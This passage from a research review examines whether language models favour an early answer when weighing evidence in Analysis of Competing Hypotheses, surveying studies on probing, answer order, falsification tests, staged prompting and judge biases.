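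The same team found the opposite pattern when Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions. The probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option the model would mention, even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's own wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was reading the model's preference rather than the correct answer. The two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe, and Han and colleagues could not determine which of these differences reversed the result.

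In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B 400 questions without answer options and kept the 258 that it answered correctly. They used a lens, which applies the model's output stage to its intermediate layers to show which word each layer ranks highest. They then checked whether the answer was the lens's top word anywhere in the prompt, before the reasoning began.

The right answer was on top in 89% to 92% of cases for questions about a single fact, depending on which of two lenses was used. It was on top in 39% to 43% of cases for questions that combined two facts, and in 53% to 63% for deductions of several steps. A plausible wrong answer reached the top in at most 5% of cases for these three types. For puzzles about putting objects in order, the right answer was on top in only 5% to 7% of cases, less often than a wrong one. So a model can have an early answer without being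 given a list of options, at least when the answer is a single familiar word. An answer such as "A faulty update interacted with an old configuration file" would be much harder to find with this method.

### An answer that the model doesn't use

Zahedi and colleagues didn't test whether the model used those early answers, but they gave an example of why this matters. They asked Gemma-3-4B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The lens could read "Texas" at the word "Dallas" and, in later layers, at the last word of the question. They replaced the part of the activations that represented the state with the part for another state. Doing this at the city's name produced the other state's capital in 92% of 40 trials with US cities, compared with at most 8% at the last word. This suggests the model worked out the capital from the state information at the city's name, even though the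 lens could also read the state at the last word.

A probe may also pick up something other than a preferred answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, and reports an AUC of 0.77 on easy questions and 0.72 on hard ones after only four tokens of reasoning. The probe could achieve this by recognising how easy a question was, without detecting which answer the model favoured. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar AUC of 0.79 from the first step of reasoning in a small Qwen model, and its full title describes the signal as "diagnostic, not causal".

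### Which part of the complaint this supports

These experiments support the claim that the model often has a readable leaning toward an answer before it writes any text, but not the stronger claim that it has already settled on one. The leaning is common when the model can answer from memory or a quick impression, and rare when it has to combine many clues in sequence. The model is therefore likely to have a leaning about an incident that resembles many others. If the engineers can explain an incident only by putting 30 log entries in order, the model is less likely to have a leaning, or may have one with little connection to the right answer.

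There is much less evidence that the model adjusts its ratings in the matrix to fit the answer it already favours. The examples of Messi as a basketball player and the cosine of 0.8 show that a model can make up support for a conclusion, but in both cases the researchers had introduced the conclusion, by steering the model or by adding a remark to the prompt. None of these studies measured how a leaning the model formed on its own affected its rating of a piece of evidence.

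An experimenter could use steering for that measurement. They would find the direction that separates cases where a model later blames the update from cases where it later blames an intruder, and push along it while the model rates the 18 cells of the database matrix. Ordinary code would then count the contradictions and rank the hypotheses, so the push could affect the verdict only through the ratings. If the model rated the 40 unharmed machines neutral more often than under equally strong random pushes, its preference would have changed how it read the evidence.

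## Experiments that put a conclusion before the evidence

An experimenter can make a model favour a hypothesis by putting a conclusion into the context before the model processes the evidence, which doesn't require access to the model's activations. In most experiments of this kind, the model either has to answer before it reasons or reasons with an answer already in its context.

### Answering first

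*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the technique, includes an early test of order. Written reasoning might help only by bringing relevant knowledge to mind, so the researchers had models give the answer first and the reasoning second. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning at all. That is to be expected of a model that writes from left to right. (Diffusion language models, the subject of *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), need not write in that order.)

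It is harder to measure how much accuracy current models lose by answering first, because many of them reason even when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, got direct answers from 36 models in two ways. They either requested the final answer without any working, or forced it by writing the opening of the answer themselves and stopping the model a few words later. On 398 competition maths problems, chain of thought raised the accuracy of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over the requested answers and by 16.0 points over the forced ones. The requested answers scored higher than the forced ones because 79% of them ran long, usually with working in them.

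Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models, so a model asked for its verdict first may still analyze the evidence before reaching one.

The effect of order also depends on the task. Ariel and colleagues found that chain of thought produced a median gain of only 0.7 points on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Comparing a case file with a list of hypotheses may be more like answering those questions than solving competition maths problems, although the answers to the Wikipedia questions are short facts rather than judgements.

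Engineers often ask for a matrix in JSON, a format with labelled fields that a program can read. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that models became less accurate on mathematical problems when they had to fill in these fields before they had finished reasoning, and that accuracy recovered when they could reason freely first. Weaker models lost a lot of accuracy, but models with spare capacity lost none. If the same holds for ACH, a form whose first field is the most likely hypothesis would be a poor choice for a small model.

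Two narrower tests also found that order matters. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that asking for the conclusion first removed the benefit of a structured reasoning method, but it tested this on only one puzzle. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found that the image-reading model LLaVA was especially sensitive to whether the answer or the explanation came first. Explanation-first replies were harder for software to read, partly because one model sometimes answered that none of the options fitted. Formatting can therefore account for some of a measured order effect.

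Asking a model to justify its answer afterwards can still improve the answer. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which three models of 8 to 24 billion parameters answered immediately and then added a justification, a summary or a statement of confidence. They did best when the prompt asked for a justification. The added text came too late to change the answer, so the benefit must have come from the instruction, which the models read before answering.

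### Ratings by model judges

Developers often use language models as judges to rate other texts, which is close to filling in a cell of a matrix. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges normally wrote a detailed explanation before their verdict. When the researchers told them to give only the verdict, their judgements became less consistent on both the easy and the hard test set. This supports reasoning before rating, but the comparison didn't include judges that gave a verdict first and then explained it.

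An earlier rating in the same prompt can also improve a later one. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) covers explanations that tell people why a system denied their request. Judges answered several questions about each explanation, including whether changing the facts it named would get the request approved and how good the explanation was. The quality ratings of one judge, Luna, separated explanations that would work from the rest with an AUC of 0.94 when all the questions were in one prompt, and 0.89 when Luna answered the quality question alone. Thinking about the outcome apparently made the quality rating more informative. Earlier cells in a single-prompt matrix could help later ones in the same way, if the earlier cells are sound.

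### Defending an early mistake

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that models make up support for an early answer. The researchers wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that a model could not be expected to work out in a single step. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and a third whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities.

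ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their replies with yes or no more than 95% of the time. Their average accuracies were 40% and 17%, and they always followed a wrong answer with a justification. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but when asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. When the researchers put the false claims back to the models in new conversations, ChatGPT rejected 67% and GPT-4 87%. Since all of these claims were false, a general tendency to answer no would also have raised the figures.

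This experiment resembles the practitioners' complaint more closely than most because the model states a conclusion and then supplies false evidence that it would have rejected in a separate call. But the questions called for an immediate yes or no, whereas an ACH prompt normally asks for a list of hypotheses first. An ACH prompt that asked for the verdict at the top of the report would be closer to the experiment's conditions.

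Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions greatly reduced the errors. The models correctly answered every senator question, at least 90% of the prime number questions and at least 70% of the flight questions. But the added instruction did not stop early mistakes from spreading. In one case ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of a city that had only two, then listed a third that did not exist. An ACH reply could go wrong in the same way, even without an early verdict, if the model misdescribed an item of evidence near the start and kept to that description in later cells.

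### Seeing its own first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how much seeing its earlier answer affects a model's next one. They asked the model which of two figures was a city's latitude, recorded its answer and confidence, and then asked again. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also gave the answer of a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The second model's answer agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blanked out.

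Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The table shows how often it changed its answer.

| Condition | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Contradictory advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |

The model never changed a visible answer when the advice was blanked out. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although this added no new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, were also more likely to keep an answer when it was visible.

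In a further test, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own answers when they were visible. A visible conclusion therefore has extra influence, but a model can still reject one that is plainly false.

Hiding the answer introduced a different error. Suppose the model is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses a. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in b should fall to

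(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

and it should keep its answer. On average, Kumaran and colleagues found that contradictory advice moved the model 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take its confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch.

With contradictory advice, the model's average confidence was 0.09 too high when it could see its first answer and 0.30 too low when it could not. Its bias toward the visible answer had partly offset its overreaction to criticism. A staged ACH tool that hides an early verdict from later calls could therefore make the model more likely to change its answer without making its judgement more accurate. However, the advice was only another model's opinion, and models may respond differently to log entries or test results.

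### How a strong belief affects the reasoning

In those experiments the conclusion was already in the text. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* instead covers beliefs that a model brings to a question. The researchers took the probabilities p₁ … pₙ that a model gave to the n possible answers before any reasoning, and measured how evenly they were spread:

entropy = −(1 / ln n) × Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

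The result is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one answer and 1 when it assigns every answer the same probability, so a low value counts as a strong belief. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for three explanations of the database failure would give an entropy of about 0.36, while probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would give about 0.99.

The main analysis tested Mistral-7B on multiple-choice common-sense questions. When the model strongly favoured one answer at the start, its reasoning was shorter, concentrated on the answer it supported, and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the answer the model had first favoured. An analyst who reasoned this way would skip the comparison that ACH requires.

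The models were also less likely to follow another model's reasoning when their own belief was strong. The researchers had one model read another's reasoning on questions where that reasoning went against the reader's first choice. On the common-sense questions, Mistral-7B adopted the other model's conclusion 83% of the time when its belief was weak and 51% of the time when it was strong. For OLMo2-7B, the figures were 78% and 50%.

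This is close to evidence fitting, since the same kind of argument had less effect on a model that disagreed strongly. But the figures don't show how often the model should have followed the argument, and a model that is confident because it knows the answer is right to resist a bad one. The study is also correlational, so questions that produce strong beliefs may differ in other ways from those that don't. All three models were small.

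Supplying the relevant facts may reduce the problem. On a set of questions that need background knowledge, chain of thought raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 3.5 points when the model had to recall the facts and by 7.4 points when the prompt included them. Llama3-8B showed the same pattern, but OLMo2-7B did not. This is a reason to supply the evidence in ACH instead of having the model generate it, as Roberts's tool does.

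### Reasoning towards a known answer

Developers sometimes give a model a question and its answer, have it write the reasoning that connects them, and train other models on that reasoning. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the known answer shapes such reasoning. The simplest of its three measures counts distinctive words from the answer that appear in the reasoning. Another measures how much more easily a model can predict the answer after reading the reasoning.

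The third measure tracks the answer's influence during writing. For a question q, an answer a and reasoning r₁ … r_T, it is the average over all tokens of

H(rₜ | q, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | q, a, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. If knowing the answer makes the model much surer of what to write next, the difference is large.

The researchers told the model to reason step by step without revealing the answer until the end, and also tried a more threatening version of that instruction. In another method, they had the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "plan", "infer" and "evaluate", with no specific results, and then follow it. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on a scale set by reference texts. Lower scores mean less dependence on the answer.

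| Instruction | Words from the answer | Influence during writing | Answer predictable from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect question and answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger version | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to conceal the answer slightly reduced the visible traces of it but increased its influence on the writing. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then think of one more often. The increase may have a more mundane explanation. Giving a model the answer separately helps it predict the reasoning at every step if the answer appears only at the end, but helps little if the reasoning mentions the answer early, because the model can then predict the rest from the reasoning alone.

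The result shows that reasoning can look less biased while depending more on the answer. If an engineer adds "do not assume the update is to blame" to a prompt, a more neutral tone therefore doesn't prove that the addition worked. The result doesn't show that a request to ignore a suspected cause would backfire, because the instruction was to conceal the answer, not to disregard it.

The outline reduced all three kinds of dependence, even though the model could still see the answer. ACH's fixed steps are a similar outline and might have a similar effect on a model that has already formed a view. But the researchers tested open-ended user requests with supplied answers, and a model filling in an ACH matrix can still adjust each rating to fit its view.

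### Choosing tests that cannot fail

ACH also asks analysts to look for evidence that would count against each hypothesis. Psychologists have studied whether people do this since 1960, when Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and had them propose other triples to find it. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" tends to try 8, 10, 12. That triple fits both the suspected rule and the real one, which was any three increasing numbers, so a yes doesn't show which is correct. Only a triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that the rule is too narrow.

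Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave models 80 games of this kind and allowed up to 45 tests per game. They compared 11 set-ups, which included three Qwen3 models run both with and without thinking mode. Under the standard prompt, success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every set-up ran more tests that fitted its current guess than tests that contradicted it.

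Longer reasoning did not correct this tendency. When Qwen3-32B switched to thinking mode, its success rate at finding rules rose from 33% to 41%, but the ratio of tests that contradicted its guess to tests that fit it fell from 1:2 to 1:7.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) asked models to work out hidden rules based on categories of words. A model might see three vertebrates when the rule was the broader category "animals". The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the games and expected only 27% of its tests to fit its hypothesis. Models without long reasoning expected between 66% and 82% of their tests to fit, and none solved more than 41% of the games. The link between using more of these tests and failing remained after the researchers allowed for differences between models, which suggests that it isn't only due to weak models being bad at both testing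 and guessing.

Both papers acknowledge that choosing a test expected to fit the hypothesis is not always a sign of bias. If the hypothesis is too broad, such a test is the right way to show that. Someone who thinks the rule is "animals" when it is really "birds" will discover the mistake by trying three dogs. In the games, tests expected to contradict the guess work better because the first guess is usually too narrow.

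These experiments also measure how a model chooses evidence, not how it rates evidence it already has. The finding therefore matters most for tools where the model collects its own evidence. A model that starts from the hypothesis that the update caused the failures might check only machines that received it, and so miss any that failed without it. When the engineers supply all six items, the model can't make this mistake, but it can still misjudge the items.

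### Changing confidence in response to evidence

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o respond to different kinds of evidence. The models answered science, trivia and arithmetic questions with no evidence, good evidence, false evidence or an irrelevant passage, and stated their confidence. Good evidence raised their confidence, as it should. On the science questions, an irrelevant passage lowered GPT-3.5's confidence from 85% to 71% and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. The passage should have left its confidence unchanged. In ACH, an item with no diagnostic value could likewise affect the verdict if the model doesn't treat it as neutral.

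False evidence often misled the models. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 incorrect working for arithmetic problems, its confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. This is almost the reverse of the practitioners' complaint, because the model accepted the evidence too readily. However, the confidence figures refer to whatever answer the model gave, which could change with the evidence, so they don't measure its confidence in a single hypothesis, as a cell-by-cell test of ACH would have to.

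He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a more general sign of entrenchment. By the averaging rule behind the reversal test, nobody should be able to predict the direction of a rational reasoner's next change of belief from its current belief. The researchers tested this by fitting a line through many questions:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

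M should be zero. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 80% on one question and 30% on another will, on average, move 5 percentage points further upward on the first than on the second. Its higher estimates tend to rise relative to its lower ones, whatever the questions are about.

Six models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper, and GPT-4o rated the belief expressed at each step. With chain of thought, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference overall. On forecasts, where the outcomes later became known, set-ups with M further from zero tended to be less accurate.

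Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings can't easily explain the positive scores. If a rating happens to start too high, the next one will usually be lower, which pushes M below zero. A systematic change in tone could explain some of the positive scores. A model may begin cautiously and write more definitely as it approaches its conclusion, so that views on both sides of 50% become more extreme. This would produce a positive M even if the model had weighed every argument fairly.

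The effect per step is small, but it can add up over a long analysis, and it appeared even though no experimenter supplied a conclusion. This result fits a gradual drift towards an initial leaning much better than the claim that the model forces all evidence to fit a story. The study by He, Shirado and colleagues examined the model's own reasoning, not its response to new outside evidence, so it doesn't show whether the drift would continue as the model worked through the rows of a matrix.

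### Listing hypotheses without endorsing one

Most of these experiments commit the model to one answer, whereas ACH begins with a list of hypotheses and no favourite among them.

In the pilot experiment *Numberwang*, eleven models tried to discover ten rules about lists of integers. In each round, the prompt asked for six possible hypotheses and one leading hypothesis, and told the models to try to falsify their ideas. On average, they found 11% of the rules, and the best model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, found four. Apart from formatting errors, they failed mainly because they didn't consistently try to falsify their hypotheses. Some added special cases to a failing rule instead of dropping it. A written list of alternatives and a warning about confirmation bias were thus not enough to make these older models test their hypotheses consistently. Since the models also had to name a leading hypothesis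 in each round, the experiment can't show how they would have done with the list alone.

Jhaveri and colleagues came closer to testing what a second hypothesis does. In one condition, the model had to state two rules, called DAX and MED, such that every triple fitted exactly one of them. The feedback named the rule that a triple fitted, instead of the standard yes or no. In another condition, the model kept one rule but had to make each triple opposite to the previous one in some respect. The table gives average success rates calculated from their results.

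| Prompt | Six set-ups with thinking | Five set-ups without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42% | 19% |
| Try opposites | 55% | 25% |
| Two complementary rules | 57% | 13% |

When models used thinking, having them consider two rules helped about as much as directly instructing them to try opposites. Without thinking, considering two rules lowered success rates, most sharply for Qwen3-32B, which fell from 33% to 10%. If ACH behaves similarly, a single prompt with several hypotheses could help a reasoning model but overload one that replies straight away. The comparison is imperfect because the second rule was only the negation of the first, whereas a disk failure and an intrusion are separate explanations, each with its own evidence.

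None of these experiments shuffled a list of hypotheses to test whether models favour the first one. He, Shirado and colleagues cite earlier work in which model judges favoured answers in certain positions, so a similar bias is plausible here, but choosing between finished answers is a different task from rating evidence against causes. Counting how often the first hypothesis is chosen in ordinary ACH replies would not show whether position matters. A model that writes its own list may put the most plausible cause first, and that cause would often be chosen even if its position had no effect.

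## Experiments comparing one prompt with separate calls

Staged ACH splits the work into smaller tasks and can also withhold earlier text from later calls. None of the experiments below used an ACH matrix, but several help separate the effects of these two changes.

### Subquestions answered apart from a suggested answer

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, comparing ordinary chain of thought with two ways of splitting up each question. In the first, the model wrote and answered subquestions one at a time within a single context. In the second, it wrote the subquestions in one call, answered each in a new call that left out the original question, and combined the answers in a final call. For example, to decide whether one band formed before another, it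 would ask separately when each had formed.

The researchers then added mistakes to the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer in the prompt.

| Measurement | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
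| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions made the answer depend much more on the written reasoning, even within one context. But it did not protect the model from the wrong suggestion, which lowered accuracy more than it did with ordinary chain of thought. Only separate contexts reduced the loss of accuracy, and they did not eliminate it, perhaps because the first and last calls still included the original question.

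Separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points when the model was given no wrong suggestion. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy was about 65% for chain of thought, 57% for subquestions in one context and 73% for separate contexts, calculated by subtracting the losses in the table. Separate contexts could therefore be worth using if the failure report includes the words "probably the update again".

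The protection didn't extend to every bias. When the correct answer to every worked example was A, none of the three methods lost more than three points. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that accuracy fell partly because the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, failed to get an answer, and asked it again. They tested only one model, which was built on the same base model as Claude 1.3.

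### Checking a draft without seeing it

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues had Llama 65B draft an answer, write questions to check its facts, answer them and revise the draft. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered the questions in one prompt that included the draft. In the two-step version, it answered them together in a new call without the draft. In the factored version, it answered each question in its own call.

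One task was to list people with a given profession who were born in a given city. When the model did not check its answers, 17% of the names it listed were correct. The figure rose to 29% with the joint version, 36% with the two-step version and 32% with the factored version. On a harder set of lists, the corresponding figures were 12%, 15%, 21% and 22%.

Hiding the draft added six or seven points. Hiding the checks from one another lost four points on one task and gained one on the other, but neither of these changes means much with only about 55 questions per task. For ACH, this suggests that keeping an early verdict out of later calls matters more than isolating every cell.

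Some steps require the model to see the separated texts together. When the model wrote biographies, its factual accuracy score was 60.8 with the joint version and 63.7 with the factored version. The score reached 71.4 when Dhuliawala and colleagues added calls that compared each check with the draft.

Checks worded as open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions that stated the claim. In the researchers' examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with a stated claim whether or not it was true. "Is this consistent with a faulty update?" is also a yes-or-no question that states a claim, so the wording of a cell's question can suggest the answer even in a separate call.

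### Splitting a task without hiding anything

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?*, compared two ways of drafting, criticising and revising a summary: a chain of three prompts, one for each stage, and a single prompt for all three. GPT-4 summarised 100 news articles both ways, and a GPT-4 judge compared each result with an ordinary summary written in one step. The revised summaries from the chain won 77 comparisons and lost 9, while those from the single prompt won 53 and lost 18.

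Sun and colleagues suggest that the single prompt leads the model to simulate revision by putting errors into the draft so that it can correct them later. GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral wrote weaker drafts when the same prompt also asked for a critique and a revision. GPT-3.5's critiques scored about twice as high with the single prompt as with separate calls, but its final summaries were worse.

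GPT-4 doesn't fit this account as well, because it doesn't appear to have weakened its draft in the single prompt. That draft beat the ordinary summary 34 times and lost 26 times. The chain's final summaries were also about 20% longer, which could have influenced the judge. Two students who compared 30 pairs from GPT-4 preferred the chain's summary in 14 and the single prompt's in 8.

Each later prompt in the chain built on the earlier output, so this experiment tested the effect of splitting the task into separate calls, not of withholding earlier output from later calls. Unlike the single prompt, the drafting call had no instruction to criticise the draft afterwards, and that difference alone may have changed what the model wrote. An ACH prompt that announces all eight steps could have a similar effect if it led the model to include a weak rival hypothesis that it could later reject in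 the matrix.

### Newer models and missing information

Later tests on stronger models are less favourable to separate calls. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions that required several facts. The models answered directly, worked through a supplied list of subquestions in one call, or answered each subquestion in an isolated call. People had checked every list, so badly planned subquestions could not explain the results.

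The table gives averages over the six question sets, calculated from their results. The last two columns show the change from direct accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct accuracy | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

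Subquestions helped the two weaker models about equally whether they were asked in one call or in separate calls. The two reasoning models did worse with separate calls than with one call on all six question sets. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that such models already work through the steps on their own. The one-call prompt also included worked examples, which may explain part of its advantage.

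These questions contained no misleading suggestion, so the experiment measured the drawbacks of separate calls but not the protection they might give against such suggestions. Nobody appears to have repeated Radhakrishnan and colleagues' three-way test on models like these.

Madhwal and colleagues had a model output "I don't know" when its direct answer disagreed with its answer from the subquestions. Checking for disagreement detected errors better than standard measures of uncertainty did. An engineer could likewise run ACH both in one prompt and in stages, then examine the cells where the two matrices differ.

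In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a staged system loses when later calls don't receive the original problem. They gave mathematical problems to 21 open models. Each stage after the first received either the previous stage's output alone or that output and the original problem, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The table shows three models' accuracy on one set of problems.

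| Model | Stages without the problem | Stages with the problem | One call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |

Giving the later stages the problem again recovered much of the loss, but one call still did best for all three. Sending the same amount of text with nearly all the words blanked out recovered nothing, so the recovery came from the information in the text rather than its length.

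The loss also depended on what the first stage had to pass on. When Gemma 3 12B had to list only the numerical quantities, withholding the problem led to a loss of 36.5 points. When it also had to list every relationship between them, the loss fell to 7.0 points. An ACH stage could lose information in the same way if it listed an unknown login, an update and a crash without recording that they happened in that order within 15 minutes.

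Bu and colleagues found a smaller loss on the only task outside mathematics that they could measure cleanly. They also note that Radhakrishnan and colleagues changed the structure of the calls and the text available to them at the same time, so the results can't be attributed entirely to either change. A staged ACH tool could avoid much of the loss by giving every call the original evidence and omitting any earlier verdict or guess at the cause.

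### Ratings made together and apart

Filling in a matrix resembles scoring a text on several qualities. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency were almost perfectly correlated (0.979), while those of human experts had a correlation of 0.315.

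They also had GPT-3.5 rate coherence at different positions in the list. Its coherence scores had a correlation of 0.400 with experts' scores when it rated coherence first and 0.368 when it rated coherence last. The decline is small, but it fits the idea that earlier scores influence later ones.

The gap between 0.979 and 0.315 is harder to interpret because the human experts gave most summaries a high score for consistency, and scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) shows that estimates of halo, the tendency of a general impression to affect every separate score, depend heavily on the statistical method. The same human essay raters had halo values of 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another. Halo also varied by model, from 0.15 to 0.49 among twelve model judges.

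A cleaner test has the same model judge each criterion both alone and in a list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this test on medical conversations with up to ten criteria each. About 89% of Qwen3-32B's individual verdicts stayed the same, but the full set of verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Repeating an evaluation with the same list gave at least 98% agreement, so random variation can't explain the difference.

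In an 18-cell matrix, 11% of the ratings is about two cells, and changing the right two would reverse the verdict in the database case. But the figures don't show that separate ratings are better, because the researchers measured the two methods' agreement with each other, not their accuracy.

Telling a model to keep its judgements separate may not be enough. *Multi-Crit* (2025) instructed models judging text and images to treat each criterion independently, but they were still more likely to favour the same response on every criterion when they rated the criteria together. Many evaluators therefore use separate calls by default, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives halo effects as a reason.

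Separate calls were not always more accurate, though. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares twelve judges using macro-F1, a score that gives each class of verdict equal weight. Separate calls scored 3.0 points lower than joint calls with written explanations, but only 0.2 points lower without them. Asking for explanations raised the score by 1.4 points in joint calls and lowered it by 1.5 points in separate calls.

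A separate call with an explanation was the worst of the four combinations, and it is how many people would design a cell-by-cell ACH tool. Perhaps explaining several criteria together helps a judge tell them apart. The result agrees with the earlier finding that the judge Luna rated explanations better when other questions were in the same prompt.

### Earlier scores passed to later calls

A new call does not produce an independent rating if the prompt includes an earlier one. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers chose that score at random, always below the pass mark of 4, without telling the models.

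Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when this information was present. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average rating fell by 0.71 points, and the average for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell by 0.27. The researchers tried chain of thought and a warning to disregard the information with one model on one scoring task, and neither reduced the total effect. In a separate test on human-labelled company data, supplying a wrong earlier label changed about 10% of correct judgements to that label.

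The size of the previous score made little difference within the range tested, so part of the effect on scores may come from other details in the prompt that suggested someone had already rejected the text.

### Adding up evidence from separate readings

Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes that a model read each source in a separate call and that a fixed rule combine the results. Wu tested this on business cases with known outcomes. The task was to choose the reasons for each outcome from a fixed list, which is close to incident analysis.

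With all the sources in one prompt, 64.5% of the reasons the model gave were correct, and it found 60.7% of the correct reasons. When it read each source separately with a summary of earlier ones, 82.4% of its reasons were correct, but it found only 45.9% of the correct ones. Wu then let the system fall back on the most common reason when the sources were inconclusive. This brought its average F1 score, which combines both measures, to 0.614, the same as the single prompt's. With only 33 test cases, even the separate calls' apparent advantage in precision is uncertain.

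Wu also proves that meeting a fixed threshold can indicate a different strength of evidence as the number of sources grows. Suppose a system accepts a cause whenever at least two sources point to it. Each reading identifies the cause with probability α = 0.9 if the cause is true and β = 0.2 if it is false. A reading that identifies the cause multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and a reading that doesn't identify it multiplies those odds by 0.1 / 0.8 = 1/8.

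If the cause has a prior probability of 0.2, its prior odds are 1 to 4. With three sources, two of which point to it, the odds become

¼ × 4.5² × ⅛ ≈ 0.63

which is a probability of about 39%. With six sources and the same two in favour, the odds are

¼ × 4.5² × (⅛)⁴ ≈ 0.0012

or a probability of about 0.1%. The system accepts the cause in both cases because it counts two votes and ignores the sources that didn't support it.

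In general, if the system requires k votes from n sources and the prior probability is π, the log odds at which it accepts a cause are

T(n) = ln(π / (1 − π)) + k ln(α / β) + (n − k) ln((1 − α) / (1 − β))

The last logarithm is negative when α is greater than β, so the standard of proof falls with every additional source. It falls faster when the readings are more reliable, because an accurate reader's failure to identify a cause is stronger evidence against that cause. If that failure carries no information, the standard does not fall as sources are added.

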